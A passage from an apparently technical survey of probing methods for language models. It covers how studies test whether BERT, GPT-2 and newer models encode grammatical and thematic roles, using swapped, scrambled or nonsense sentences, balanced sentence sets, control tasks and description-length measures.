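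Something very similar happens in image recognition. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on pictures in which a simple cue nearly always matched the right answer. In one set, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a coat or a dress in its bottom half. The task was to recognise the garment, but during training each digit always appeared with the same garment, and the network learned to rely on the digit. When the digit and garment no longer matched, its worst-group accuracy was 0 percent.

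Kirichenko and colleagues then froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its last internal vectors, using a balanced set in which the digit did not help predict the garment. The new classifier recognised the garments with high accuracy, even for the combinations that the original network had always got wrong. The vectors had therefore contained the information, but the network's final step had not used it. They could not recover the answer as accurately when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit, and the digit had matched the answer perfectly in training.

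This closely resembles probing, because a probe is also a small classifier on top of frozen vectors. It shows that a probe can score zero on atypical cases even when the vectors contain the information. It doesn't show that BERT's early layers contain information about grammatical role. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the vector at layer 0 encodes only the word and its position, and the model needs at least one layer to bring in information from other words.

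Yetman argues that if every probe tried has failed, that is strong evidence that the information is absent, though later work could overturn it. But the 2022 experiment tried only one kind of probe on one mixture of sentences. The obvious next test for BERT's early layers is to train a new probe on equal numbers of typical and atypical nouns. If that probe classified both groups correctly at layer 2, grammatical role was available there and the original probe had missed it. If it still failed on the atypical nouns, the case for absence would be considerably stronger.

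## Swapping, shuffling and replacing the words of a sentence

Researchers can also make atypical cases instead of looking for them in a treebank. Papadimitriou and colleagues did this by swapping the subject and object of real sentences, so that "The chef chopped the onion" became "The onion chopped the chef".

### The swap test

The two versions contain the same words. Suppose a probe's output for "onion" depended only on which words were in the sentence, not on their order. The probe would then give "onion" the same probability of being a subject in both versions, say 0.2, which would be right for the original sentence and wrong for the swapped one. The same is true for every noun, so the probe would score exactly 50 percent on the pairs. Any accuracy above that must come from word order.

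The design also avoids the selection effect that complicates the split of natural sentences. A swap changes a noun's true role but not its static embedding, so every typical noun becomes atypical and vice versa. Half the nouns in the pairs are therefore typical whichever static probe is used to sort them, and noise in that probe can't change the 50 percent baseline.

To build the pairs, the researchers searched the treebank for verbs whose subject and object were nouns rather than pronouns. The two nouns had to be both singular or both plural, so that the verb would still agree with its subject after the swap. They also left out nouns that were part of compounds or full names, because a swap would have split the compound or name. They then ran their existing probes, trained on ordinary sentences, on both versions of each sentence.

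In the higher layers of BERT, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy. The paper again plots average probabilities, with one line for nouns that were objects in the original sentences and another for the same nouns after the swap made them subjects. The lines separate as BERT processes the sentence, so its later vectors for "onion" depend on where the word stands.

GPT-2 gave similar results, but the swap is a weaker control for that model because its vector for a noun depends only on the noun and the words before it. The words before "onion" are "The chef chopped the" in the original sentence and only "The" in the swapped one. The two vectors could therefore differ because different words came earlier, even if they carry no information about the order of those words.

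### What the automatic swaps look like

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe their examples as "in-distribution", meaning similar to the text the models saw in training. They contrast these examples with nonsense sentences, whose words would rarely occur together. The description fits the natural sentences in their first experiment but fits the swapped ones less well.

The paper prints a random sample of ten swaps, and at least four are ill-formed. One has "Professor interviewed Assistant Wikinews", because the swap split the title "Assistant Professor" despite the filter. In another, "This approach shows a more realistic video to playing Quidditch", the phrase "to playing Quidditch" belonged with "approach" and makes no sense after "video". A third contains "a high-level information". Because the sample is so small, the share of ill-formed swaps in the whole set could be anywhere from about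 17 to 69 percent.

Other swaps are grammatical but don't test what they should. "When the inches become a few plants tall" comes from a sentence about plants growing a few inches, where "inches" isn't an ordinary object of the verb. "His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy" is as plausible as the original, so the words give little evidence for either reading. The researchers didn't require the original nouns to be typical, and note that a natural sentence such as "The onion made the chef cry" already puts its nouns in unexpected roles.

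Broken sentences and doubtful labels would normally lower a probe's accuracy, so they don't undermine the main result. If anything, they make the high accuracy in the later layers more impressive. Low accuracy in the early layers is harder to interpret, because it might partly reflect the odd input.

The swap also leaves articles, adjectives and possessives where they were. "A girl raises her hand" becomes "A hand raises her girl", so "girl" now follows "her". A noun that follows "her" or "its" is probably more often an object than a subject, since the possessive usually refers back to someone or something already mentioned. A probe could use this pattern without any information about the noun's relation to the verb. Some of the gap between the two lines may therefore come from the change in the words next to each noun.

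### Scrambling the words locally

English subjects usually come early in a sentence and objects late, so a probe might succeed on swapped sentences by using only a noun's rough position. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. For example, "The chef chopped the onion" could become "chopped The chef onion the".

This scrambling preserves a good deal of information about position. Two nouns that start four or more places apart can't change order, because they can move at most four places closer together and can't land in the same slot. But the scrambling easily reverses a noun and a nearby verb, as in the example, where "chef" now comes after "chopped".

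On the scrambled sentences, accuracy for typical nouns stayed steady across BERT's layers, while accuracy for atypical nouns was close to chance. So a noun's rough position is not enough to explain the high accuracy on intact sentences. But scrambling also disrupts cues much simpler than grammatical structure, so the result doesn't show that BERT works out the structure of a clause. For example, the rule "a noun just before a verb is its subject" would work on most intact sentences and fail on many scrambled ones.

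A score near 50 percent on atypical nouns also suggests that something offset the word's own bias, and the word's rough position in the sentence is a likely candidate.

The paper describes this test inconsistently. Its introduction describes testing the existing probes on scrambled sentences, while its method section describes training new probes on scrambled sentences as well. The second would be stronger evidence, because a probe trained only on normal sentences might fail on scrambled ones just because their vectors differ from those it learned from. But because BERT learned from normal text, its vectors for scrambled sentences may be unusual in ways that have little to do with grammatical role, even if the probes are new.

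### Replacing words with nonsense

In both tests the nouns keep their meanings. A more drastic approach is to remove the meanings and keep the grammar, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky" ("the slithy toves"). Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test set of such sentences by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in treebank sentences with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. They gave the pseudowords regular English endings and left the small grammatical words in place. "The chef chopped the onion" might become "The blem frished the torb".

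Their probes predicted the grammatical tree of a whole sentence, which links each word to the word it depends on. In the chef sentence, "chef" and "onion" each link to "chopped", and each "the" links to its noun. The researchers trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a model closely related to BERT). The perceptron probe predicts the tree, and its score is the percentage of links it gets right. The structural probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words. For example, "chef" and "onion" are two links apart. Its score is a rank correlation between the predicted and true distances.

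Every model did worse on the nonsense sentences. With the perceptron probe, scores fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the best simple baseline, which was static word vectors with position information added.

The baseline for the structural probe ignores the words and always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 (53 percent), and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017 (77 percent). GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next one. The percentages for BERT and RoBERTa make the change look larger than it was. The baseline's score is the same on both test sets, so the 53 percent drop in BERT's lead is a fall of 0.041 in its correlation.

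Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that probes trained on normal text use meaning to help predict grammar. They did not conclude that BERT lacks grammatical information, because the weakness might lie in the probes, which were trained only on normal sentences. They wrote that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few pseudowords to do this.

Some of the drop may come from how the models handle unknown words. When a model splits a word into several tokens, the probe receives only the first token's vector. Models tend to split unfamiliar words, so for many pseudowords the probe probably received the vector of a fragment.

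Maudslay and Cotterell also anticipated the later argument about averages, warning that correct answers on many easy links may hide mistakes on a few hard ones. Guessing is also easier with their simplified trees, which leave out the labels and directions of links. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, some far more common than others, compared with more than a billion when labels and directions are included.

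### Replacing words with other real words

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, used real words to avoid the problem of unfamiliar ones. They replaced each content word with another that appears elsewhere in the treebank in the same grammatical context, then corrected details such as "a" and "an". They criticised earlier nonsense sentences for ignoring constraints such as whether a verb can take an object. In a small comparison, annotators judged 78 percent of 39 English sentences made with their method grammatical, compared with 36 percent of sentences made with an earlier real-word method.

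Accuracy fell much less than it did on Jabberwocky sentences. On English, the share of words that the probe linked to the right word fell 3.8 points from 74.2 percent for multilingual BERT, and 5.5 points for mGPT, a multilingual model that reads from left to right. The largest drop was 12.6 points, for mGPT on Arabic. Because most of the accuracy remained, Arps and colleagues suggested that the probe learns grammar independently of meaning.

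The two studies used different models and probes, so the difference between a loss of about 4 points and one of 15 may not be due to pseudowords alone. The real-word method breaks the connections between words, such as the one between "chef" and "chopped", but doesn't fully remove each word's own bias towards a grammatical role. A replacement must have had the same grammatical relation elsewhere in the treebank, so a noun that replaces a subject has been a subject at least once. Words that are often subjects can still fill subject positions more often than others.

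Arps and colleagues tried dropping this requirement, choosing replacements only by part of speech and the language-specific rules. The probes then did worse. The new sentences may have been less grammatical, or the probes may have lost a useful cue, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Evidence from newer models suggests that implausible meanings needn't lower a probe's accuracy much. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed 25 models with up to 14 billion parameters for whether a sentence was grammatical. Their simple probe classified new sentences using the difference between the average vector of the grammatical sentences and that of the ungrammatical ones. Probes fitted on plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.06 points of accuracy when tested on implausible ones, but about 10 percent of the fits that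 had worked on plausible sentences no longer passed the threshold for success. The task was also different, since a sentence can be recognisably grammatical even if a probe can't tell who did what to whom. Li and Kim leave tests with pseudowords to future work.

### Training the model on shuffled text

All these experiments change the sentences that a trained model reads. Sinha and colleagues instead shuffled the training text of models with the same design as RoBERTa, then probed the models with normal sentences. For one model, they moved every word in a training sentence to a new position. For others, they kept some groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together when shuffling. They trained a further model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so its training text had no real sentences.

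Probing for grammatical links, like predicting tree depth, failed to separate these models clearly from one trained normally. A probe using a small neural network scored 80.4 percent on the normal model, 78.2 percent on the model whose shuffled training text kept some pairs of neighbouring words together, 74.2 percent on the model trained on random words, and 69.3 percent on the fully shuffled model. A simpler linear probe scored 66.3 percent on the normal model and 65.7 percent on the random-word model, although the random-word result varied by several points between runs.

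The researchers then ran tests without a trained classifier. They hid a verb and checked whether the model gave the correct form, such as "are", a higher probability than the incorrect one, "is". On sentences with a misleading noun between subject and verb, the normal model chose correctly 91.2 percent of the time, the model trained with pairs kept together 61.3 percent, and the fully shuffled model 59.0 percent. The gap between the first two models was about 30 points on this test, compared with about 2 points on the probe.

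This contrast does not hold in every test. On a set of nonsense sentences, the normal model scored 68.7 percent and the fully shuffled one 68.1, with large variation between training runs. Some trained probes also showed a clear difference between the models. On detecting whether two neighbouring words had changed places, the normal model scored 81.8 percent and the fully shuffled model 58.4. On telling whether the subject was singular or plural, which the noun itself usually reveals, they scored 85.1 and 83.5. So whether a trained probe distinguishes the models depends heavily on whether its task requires word order.

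Ravishankar and colleagues questioned how thoroughly shuffling had removed information about word order from the models. They trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence. The probe was right about 81 percent of the time for the model trained on normal text and 65 to 72 percent for the one trained on fully shuffled text. It was close to chance for a model without position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position.

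They identified several ways for information about word order to survive shuffling. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the fragments of a long word stayed in their normal order, and training still encouraged the model to attend to neighbouring positions. In short sentences, shuffling often leaves some original neighbours together by chance. Even shuffling after the split leaves a little information about order, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

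The result for word pairs shows that the final vectors still contain position, but not that the model learned what English word order means. The model receives each token's position as part of its input, so the probe may be recovering information that merely passed through the network.

Ravishankar and colleagues sorted the results of the probe for grammatical links by the distance between the two linked words. The fully shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words and did worse on longer links. An overall score combines short and long links, so a model with mostly local information about word order can look as if it has captured much of the grammar.

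The shuffled model also did worse on tasks where word order shows who did what. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", for example, either man could have done the explaining if word order is ignored. On such sentences, accuracy fell from 73.5 percent for the normal model to 62.9 percent for the fully shuffled one, even after further training on the task with normal text.

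Larger models don't seem to overcome random shuffling. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on altered text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. When the shuffle followed a fixed rule, perplexity was 21.8 percent higher than on normal text for the smallest model and 17.0 percent higher for the largest. When the shuffle was random, the gap was 33.6 percent for the smallest model and 39.3 percent for the largest. A model can't learn to undo a random shuffle as it can a fixed rule, because the shuffled text no longer determines the original order. These models had already learned normal English, and Jia and colleagues did not probe their internal vectors.

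### Choosing what to remove

The alterations remove different things, and none removes only the lexical cue.

| Alteration | What it removes | What it leaves | How natural the probed sentences are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping subject and object (Papadimitriou and colleagues) | The link between the set of words and the correct role | Real words and an intact sentence frame | Often odd, sometimes ill-formed |
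| Local scrambling (Papadimitriou and colleagues) | Exact order, especially around the verb | Word meanings and rough position | Ungrammatical |
| Pseudowords (Maudslay and Cotterell) | Meanings of the replaced words | Order, endings and grammatical words | Grammatical in form, with unknown words |
| Other real words (Arps and colleagues) | Usual combinations of words | Order and some of each word's bias towards a role | Mostly grammatical nonsense |
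| Shuffled training text (Sinha and colleagues) | Most of the model's evidence about order | Which words occur together, and some local order | Normal |

Swapping is the most direct of these tests for grammatical role, because the words stay familiar but no longer help identify the role. A probe's success on swapped sentences is hard to explain without word order. Failure is harder to interpret in any test that alters the probed sentences, because the probe may fail because the input is strange. This problem is especially serious for Jabberwocky sentences.

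Shuffled training avoids this problem because it leaves the probed sentences unchanged. It can't show what an ordinary BERT represents, because the shuffled model is a different model, but it can show whether a probing task is demanding enough to distinguish the two. A task isn't demanding enough if a model trained on random words scores within a point of a normal one.

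## Sentence sets where typical cues are balanced or reversed

To avoid the broken sentences that automatic swapping produces, researchers can write natural, reversible sentences from scratch. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models on sentences like these.

Results on ordinary text show why sentence sets with balanced or reversed cues are useful. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia articles, froze their layers, and trained a simple readout to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence about a dog walking in a park. The readout scored between 36 and 45 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 24 to 26 for untrained networks, so training on text clearly helped. But the meanings of "dog" and "walk" are enough to suggest that the dog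 took the walk, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from sentence structure.

### Similar structure or similar meaning

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, studied thematic roles, which describe each participant's part in an event rather than its grammatical role. The agent does the action and the patient undergoes it. In "The tiger punched the panther", the tiger is both subject and agent. In "The tiger was punched by the panther", the tiger is still the subject but is now the patient.

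Their first experiment used 94 base sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", with four variants of each.

| Variant | Who did what to whom | Structure | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The attorney rescued the writer" | Same | Same | Near-synonyms |
| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | Same | Passive | Same, plus "was" and "by" |
| "The author saved the lawyer" | Reversed | Same | Same |
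| "The attorney was rescued by the writer" | Reversed | Passive | Near-synonyms, plus "was" and "by" |

The researchers tested BERT, GPT-2 and two larger models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They represented each sentence by a single vector, taken from a special marker at the start of the input for BERT and from the final full stop for the other models. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of each base sentence and its variants. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

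In all four models, "The lawyer saved the author" was more similar to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer". The models' vectors were therefore closer for sentences with the same structure but opposite meanings than for sentences with the same meaning but different structures. The researchers estimated that this pattern would hold for at least 95 percent of such sentence sets in BERT and for 77 to 91 percent in Llama 2.

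People showed the opposite pattern. The researchers analysed ratings from 117 students, who scored the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). The students rated the passive version as much more similar to the base sentence than the reversed version, which they rated no higher than the variant that changed the roles, the structure and the words.

Denning and colleagues concluded that syntax influences the models' vectors more than thematic roles do. Shared words may also have contributed to this result, because the reversed version contains the same words as the base sentence, while the passive adds two. In every model, the reversed version was even more similar to the base sentence than the near-synonym version, which kept both the roles and the structure.

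Overall similarity also can't show that information is missing. Suppose a sentence vector has 768 entries, each either 1 or −1. If reversing the roles flips 10 entries and making the sentence passive flips 100, their cosine similarities to the original are 0.97 and 0.74. The role-reversed sentence is much closer to the original, but a classifier that read those 10 entries could identify the roles perfectly. The second experiment therefore used trained classifiers.

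### Twelve ways to say who gave the milk

A classifier could tell that a simple active sentence and a simple passive sentence have the same meaning just by checking that the nouns change places and only one sentence contains "by". To prevent tricks like this, Denning and colleagues wrote sentences with three participants in 12 structures, including "The man gave the woman the milk", "The milk was given to the woman by the man" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". Each structure had a second version in which the woman gave the milk to the man. With 50 sets of words, this made 1,200 sentences.

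The researchers trained a linear classifier on the difference between two sentence vectors to judge whether the sentences had the same agent and patient or had them swapped. They trained it on 10 of the 12 structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two test structures. Half of the test pairs had matching roles, so guessing would score 50 percent.

Many of the classifiers beat chance, but accuracy was mostly below 60 percent. The best result came from layer 5 of GPT-2, where the 95 percent confidence interval for average accuracy was 59 to 67 percent. In that layer, accuracy was 99.5 percent for one pair of held-out structures and 32 percent for another, and it was at or below chance for nearly 35 percent of the pairs. Each test had 200 sentence pairs, so guessing would rarely give a score more than about 7 points from 50, and a score of 32 percent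 suggests that the classifier had learned a cue that worked in the training structures but led to wrong answers in the new ones.

The researchers got much better results from BERT's attention heads, the parts of each layer that set how much each word's vector draws on every other word. For each sentence, they recorded ten of a head's attention weights, all between content words, and they trained a separate classifier for each of BERT's 144 heads. The best head, head 5 in layer 11, reached 79 percent accuracy and stayed between 78 and 80 percent however much the two structures differed. Across most structures, the verb's attention weight was higher for the agent than for the patient. Picking the best of 144 heads slightly inflates the score, but such even results are unlikely to be due to chance.

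For comparison, the researchers reported that 70 percent of people rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with opposite roles. This figure doesn't measure how well people identify agents, because the researchers didn't ask them to. Someone may fully understand both sentences and still base a similarity rating on something else.

### Does this contradict the result from BERT?

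Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found that probes on BERT's later layers classified subjects and objects accurately, even after the two were swapped. The study that found weak results from sentence vectors measured something different, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

The 2022 probes used the vector of the noun itself, while Denning and colleagues used one vector for the whole sentence. BERT could encode each noun's role clearly in that noun's vector without collecting the roles in the vector of the marker at the start. In the first experiment, the researchers also averaged the vectors of all the words, and the results were much the same. But averaging can erase the information about which noun has which role. Suppose each noun's vector is the sum of a part for the word and a part for its role. The average for "The chef chopped the onion" then combines *chef + subject*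 with *onion + object*, while the average for the swapped sentence combines *onion + subject* with *chef + object*. These averages are identical, although a probe on either noun would get its role right.

The studies also tested different properties. Most of the swapped sentences in the 2022 study were active, so a probe could succeed by identifying the subject. The 2025 classifiers had to assign the same role in the event to the subject of an active sentence and the noun after "by" in a passive one. The earlier study of 24 languages had found that probes for subjecthood gave no clear result for the subjects of passives. The 2025 test was also harder because whole structures were held out of training, while the 2022 probes were trained and tested on ordinary English sentences.

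These results are compatible. BERT's noun vectors can distinguish subjects from objects, and at least some of its attention heads track agents, but its sentence vector holds little information about agents that a linear classifier can apply to new structures.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models, one version of Qwen3.6 and two of Gemma 3, with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Their 2,400 sentences used three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. Each person appeared equally often as agent and patient, and equally often first and second, so neither the word nor its position revealed the role. When they trained a linear probe on the last token's vector and tested it on sentences about the same pair of people, it identified the role with 97.5 to 98.9 percent accuracy. When they trained it on two pairs and tested it on the third,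 accuracy fell to 28.3 percent.

Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance score to their probing setup rather than to the models. The contrast suggests that the last vector contains the roles, in a form that depends on the people involved. The direction that separates "the doctor is the agent" from "the nurse is the agent" might differ from the one that separates the same roles for a teacher and a student. A single linear classifier would then struggle with 50 sets of nouns, as in the 2025 study. This could explain that study's low scores, although the models are too different for a direct comparison, and the newer ones may simply represent roles better.

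When the probe used the noun's vector instead, it scored 59 to 64 percent on the unfamiliar pair. Even a perfect probe would score only about 75 percent, because it could only guess the role of a noun that comes first, and half of the nouns do. Like GPT-2, these models process text from left to right, so the vector for "doctor" is the same in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer".

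### One-sided errors in Greek

Average accuracy on a balanced sentence set can still mislead if a probe makes nearly all its errors on one type of sentence. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in Greek, where the verb can come before its subject without changing who did what. The study used pairs of sentences meaning, for example, "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". The clause inside the sentence had the usual order, "the student likes", in one version and the order "likes the student" in the other. Both versions had the same words and meaning, so a probe could tell them apart only by word order.

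The main experiment used 128 sentences and a Greek version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained and tested a separate probe at each layer. The probes distinguished the two orders best in the middle layers, and their accuracy fell towards chance in the last ones. This pattern suggests that the late layers gradually lose the information. To check whether the information instead changes form, the researchers trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers.

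On the early layers where the transfer failed most clearly, the probe was right 49.3 percent of the time. That looks like guessing. But it classified 98.0 percent of the sentences with the usual order correctly and only 0.7 percent of those with the unusual order, because it called nearly everything usual. With equal numbers of each,

average accuracy = (98.0 + 0.7) / 2 ≈ 49.3 percent

A probe that guessed at random would have almost the same average accuracy as the Greek probe, but it would score about 50 percent on each group. Worst-group accuracy distinguishes the two, since the Greek probe's is only 0.7 percent. The balanced design kept the Greek probe's average low. If 90 percent of the test sentences had the usual order, as they might in ordinary text, the same probe would score 0.9 × 98.0 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88 percent, and would appear to work well.

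Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that the late layers recode sentences towards the usual order. The one-sided errors are weak evidence for this, because a shift in scale between layers could also cause them. All the early-layer values may fall on one side of a threshold set in the late layers, just as every day would count as cold if a warmth threshold of 60 degrees Fahrenheit were applied to readings in Celsius.

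Two other results are harder to explain by a shift alone. On early-layer data, the probe more often than not scored sentences with the unusual order as more usual than those with the usual order. Most of the probes' weights also changed sign around layer 22. So the relationship between the model's internal values and word order seems to change direction. But the probe used only four summary statistics of those values at each layer (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), which reveal little about what the full vectors contain.

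### Two labels that coincide

Even a perfectly balanced test set can fail to show which of two properties a probe has learned. Li and Webb (2026) demonstrated this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* with a GPT-2-sized model trained from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. With words in place of the tokens, a prompt might be "sun map sun, fig cup". The first three words follow the rule ABA, so the answer is "fig". In "sun map map, fig cup", the rule is ABB, so the answer is "cup".

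They trained probes at every layer on prompts that followed only one of the rules. The two words at the end were always the same, but their order varied. Suppose a probe trained on ABA prompts learns to predict whether "fig" is the answer. Under this rule, the answer is always the word that plays role A, which comes first. A probe that detects whether "fig" plays role A therefore makes the same predictions as one that detects whether "fig" is the answer, and no amount of ABA data can distinguish them.

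Testing the probes on the other rule separates the role from the answer, because the answer is now the word in role B. In layers 0 to 4, the probes' predictions always matched the role and never the answer. The share that matched the answer rose to 29 percent in layer 5, 73 percent in layer 6 and 100 percent from layer 7 onwards. An ordinary layer profile based on one rule would presumably have stayed near 100 percent throughout and hidden this change.

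Li and Webb take the early result as evidence that those layers represent roles abstractly. The probe result alone doesn't require that interpretation, because the probe reads the vector at the last position, where the input is the word in role B. There are only two possible words, so if the last word is "cup", then "fig" must be in role A. The static embedding of the last word is therefore enough to identify the roles, and the early layers' success may come from this lexical cue. The score of zero for roles in the later layers also doesn't show that the role information is gone. A probe trained on one rule could use either signal, and may have used the stronger one.

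In the same study, the researchers trained models on data where some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B, then reversed this cue by swapping the two groups in the test. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts, regardless of how many tokens had a fixed role. But when every token had a fixed role in training, these models failed the reversed test. Models with much larger vocabularies passed both tests. The ordinary test score therefore couldn't distinguish a model that had learned the rule from one that had learned which role each token takes.

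### How long the words keep their influence

The 2022 layer profiles suggest that early layers reflect the words and later layers reflect the structure of the sentence. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested how far the influence of the words lasts in recent models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They compared three sentences at a time. In one set, the first sentence describes a child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake, and the second paraphrases it. The third reuses the words of the first but swaps the two objects, so that the child is holding the cupcake and looking at the spoon.

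A layer passed if the vectors of the two sentences with the same meaning were closer to each other than either was to the third. If the distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time.

Failures became less common in the later layers but never disappeared. Even models trained to place similar meanings close together had trouble when only a relation or an attribute changed, although they were nearly perfect on easier items where a name changed. These results extend the similarity finding of Denning and colleagues to newer models and have the same limitation. They show that shared words strongly affect the distances between vectors, but the vectors may still contain the correct meaning.

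Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the token at each position from its vector. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the model, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. A steady change from words to structure would not produce this pattern. Scores on several tests of meaning also dipped in the middle layers.

One result from a much larger model seems at first to challenge the idea that structure emerges in later layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They compared sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". On a scale where unrelated sentences score 0 and a perfect match scores 1, their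 similarity was above 0.7 in every layer, including the earliest. Paraphrases became similar only in the middle layers.

But a sequence of parts of speech is partly a lexical property. A static embedding already contains much information about whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the two example sentences also share "We" and "the". An early layer could therefore match such sentences without computing how their words relate. The late rise for paraphrases fits the simple picture better, because recognising that two sentences with different structures mean the same thing requires combining their words.

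Information that depends on the rest of the sentence does become easier to find in later layers, but it adds to the information about the words rather than replacing it. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reached a compatible conclusion by reversing the usual direction of probing. They used features of words and of syntax to reconstruct the internal vectors of BERT and several speech models, and found that each kind of feature contributed something the other didn't.

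## Control tasks and the probe's own capacity to learn

Because information about individual words survives into late layers, a probe can score well by identifying each word and assigning the label it usually had in training. The probe has then learned the task from its training examples, and the layer has supplied little more than the word's identity. A large enough probe with enough examples could do this on any layer that keeps different words distinct. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure a probe's capacity to learn this way.

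### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang started with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Onion" might become a preposition and "chopped" a plural noun. Each word kept its random tag in every sentence. They then trained a new probe of the same design on the same vectors to predict these tags.

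The random tags have no connection with grammar or meaning, so learning that "onion" is a preposition doesn't help with "carrot". The probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise the tag. For words that never appeared in training, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of static word vectors. On the first LSTM layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one small hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are nearly tied on the real task, but the network could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its high score is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

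The network had 1,000 hidden units. Cutting them to 10 lowered its accuracy to 80.6 percent on the control task and by only 0.1 points on the real task. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random units during training, instead reduced selectivity to 4.1 points.

The results were worse for predicting grammatical links between words. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word one of three arbitrary rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The one-hidden-layer network scored 92.3 percent on the grammatical links and 93.0 percent on the arbitrary ones.

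### Two rankings of ELMo's layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes for part of speech did better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2 percent compared with 96.6 percent on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which is closer to the static vectors, and that probes there rely on it more.

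These figures imply control accuracies of 71.2 percent on the first layer and 65.2 percent on the second. From the first layer to the second, the probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real tags and 6.0 points on random ones, which accounts for the 5.4-point gain in selectivity. The second layer was more selective because words were harder to memorise from it. That fits Hewitt and Liang's explanation, but it doesn't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The reversal also didn't hold for every probe. On grammatical links, their simplest probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 points) than on the second (6.2 points).

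Selectivity was more useful in a comparison with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's static vectors through an LSTM with random weights, and a linear probe on the output tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly, compared with 96.6 percent for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was lower on the untrained network, at only 20.6 points. The probe on ELMo's second layer was about as accurate with much poorer access to word identity, so it was probably using something that ELMo had learned, even though the accuracies alone suggest that training added almost nothing.

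### Counting the effort of learning

Hewitt and Liang had to adjust the size of their probes by hand to find selective ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that includes how hard the labels are to learn. Suppose Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. A label with a probability of 0.99 needs about 0.01 bits, one with a probability of 0.5 needs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 needs about 6.6 bits.

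Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the total has to cover the cost of giving him one. In what Voita and Titov call the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels:

description length = bits for the weights + bits for the labels, given the probe

A simple rule needs few weights, and they needn't be very precise, so it is cheap to send. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels at full price, and then she and Bob train identical probes on them. She uses that probe to encode the next block of labels, both of them retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If *K* is the number of possible labels and *t* the size of the first block, then

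description length = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label, under the latest probe)

A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples keeps this total low.

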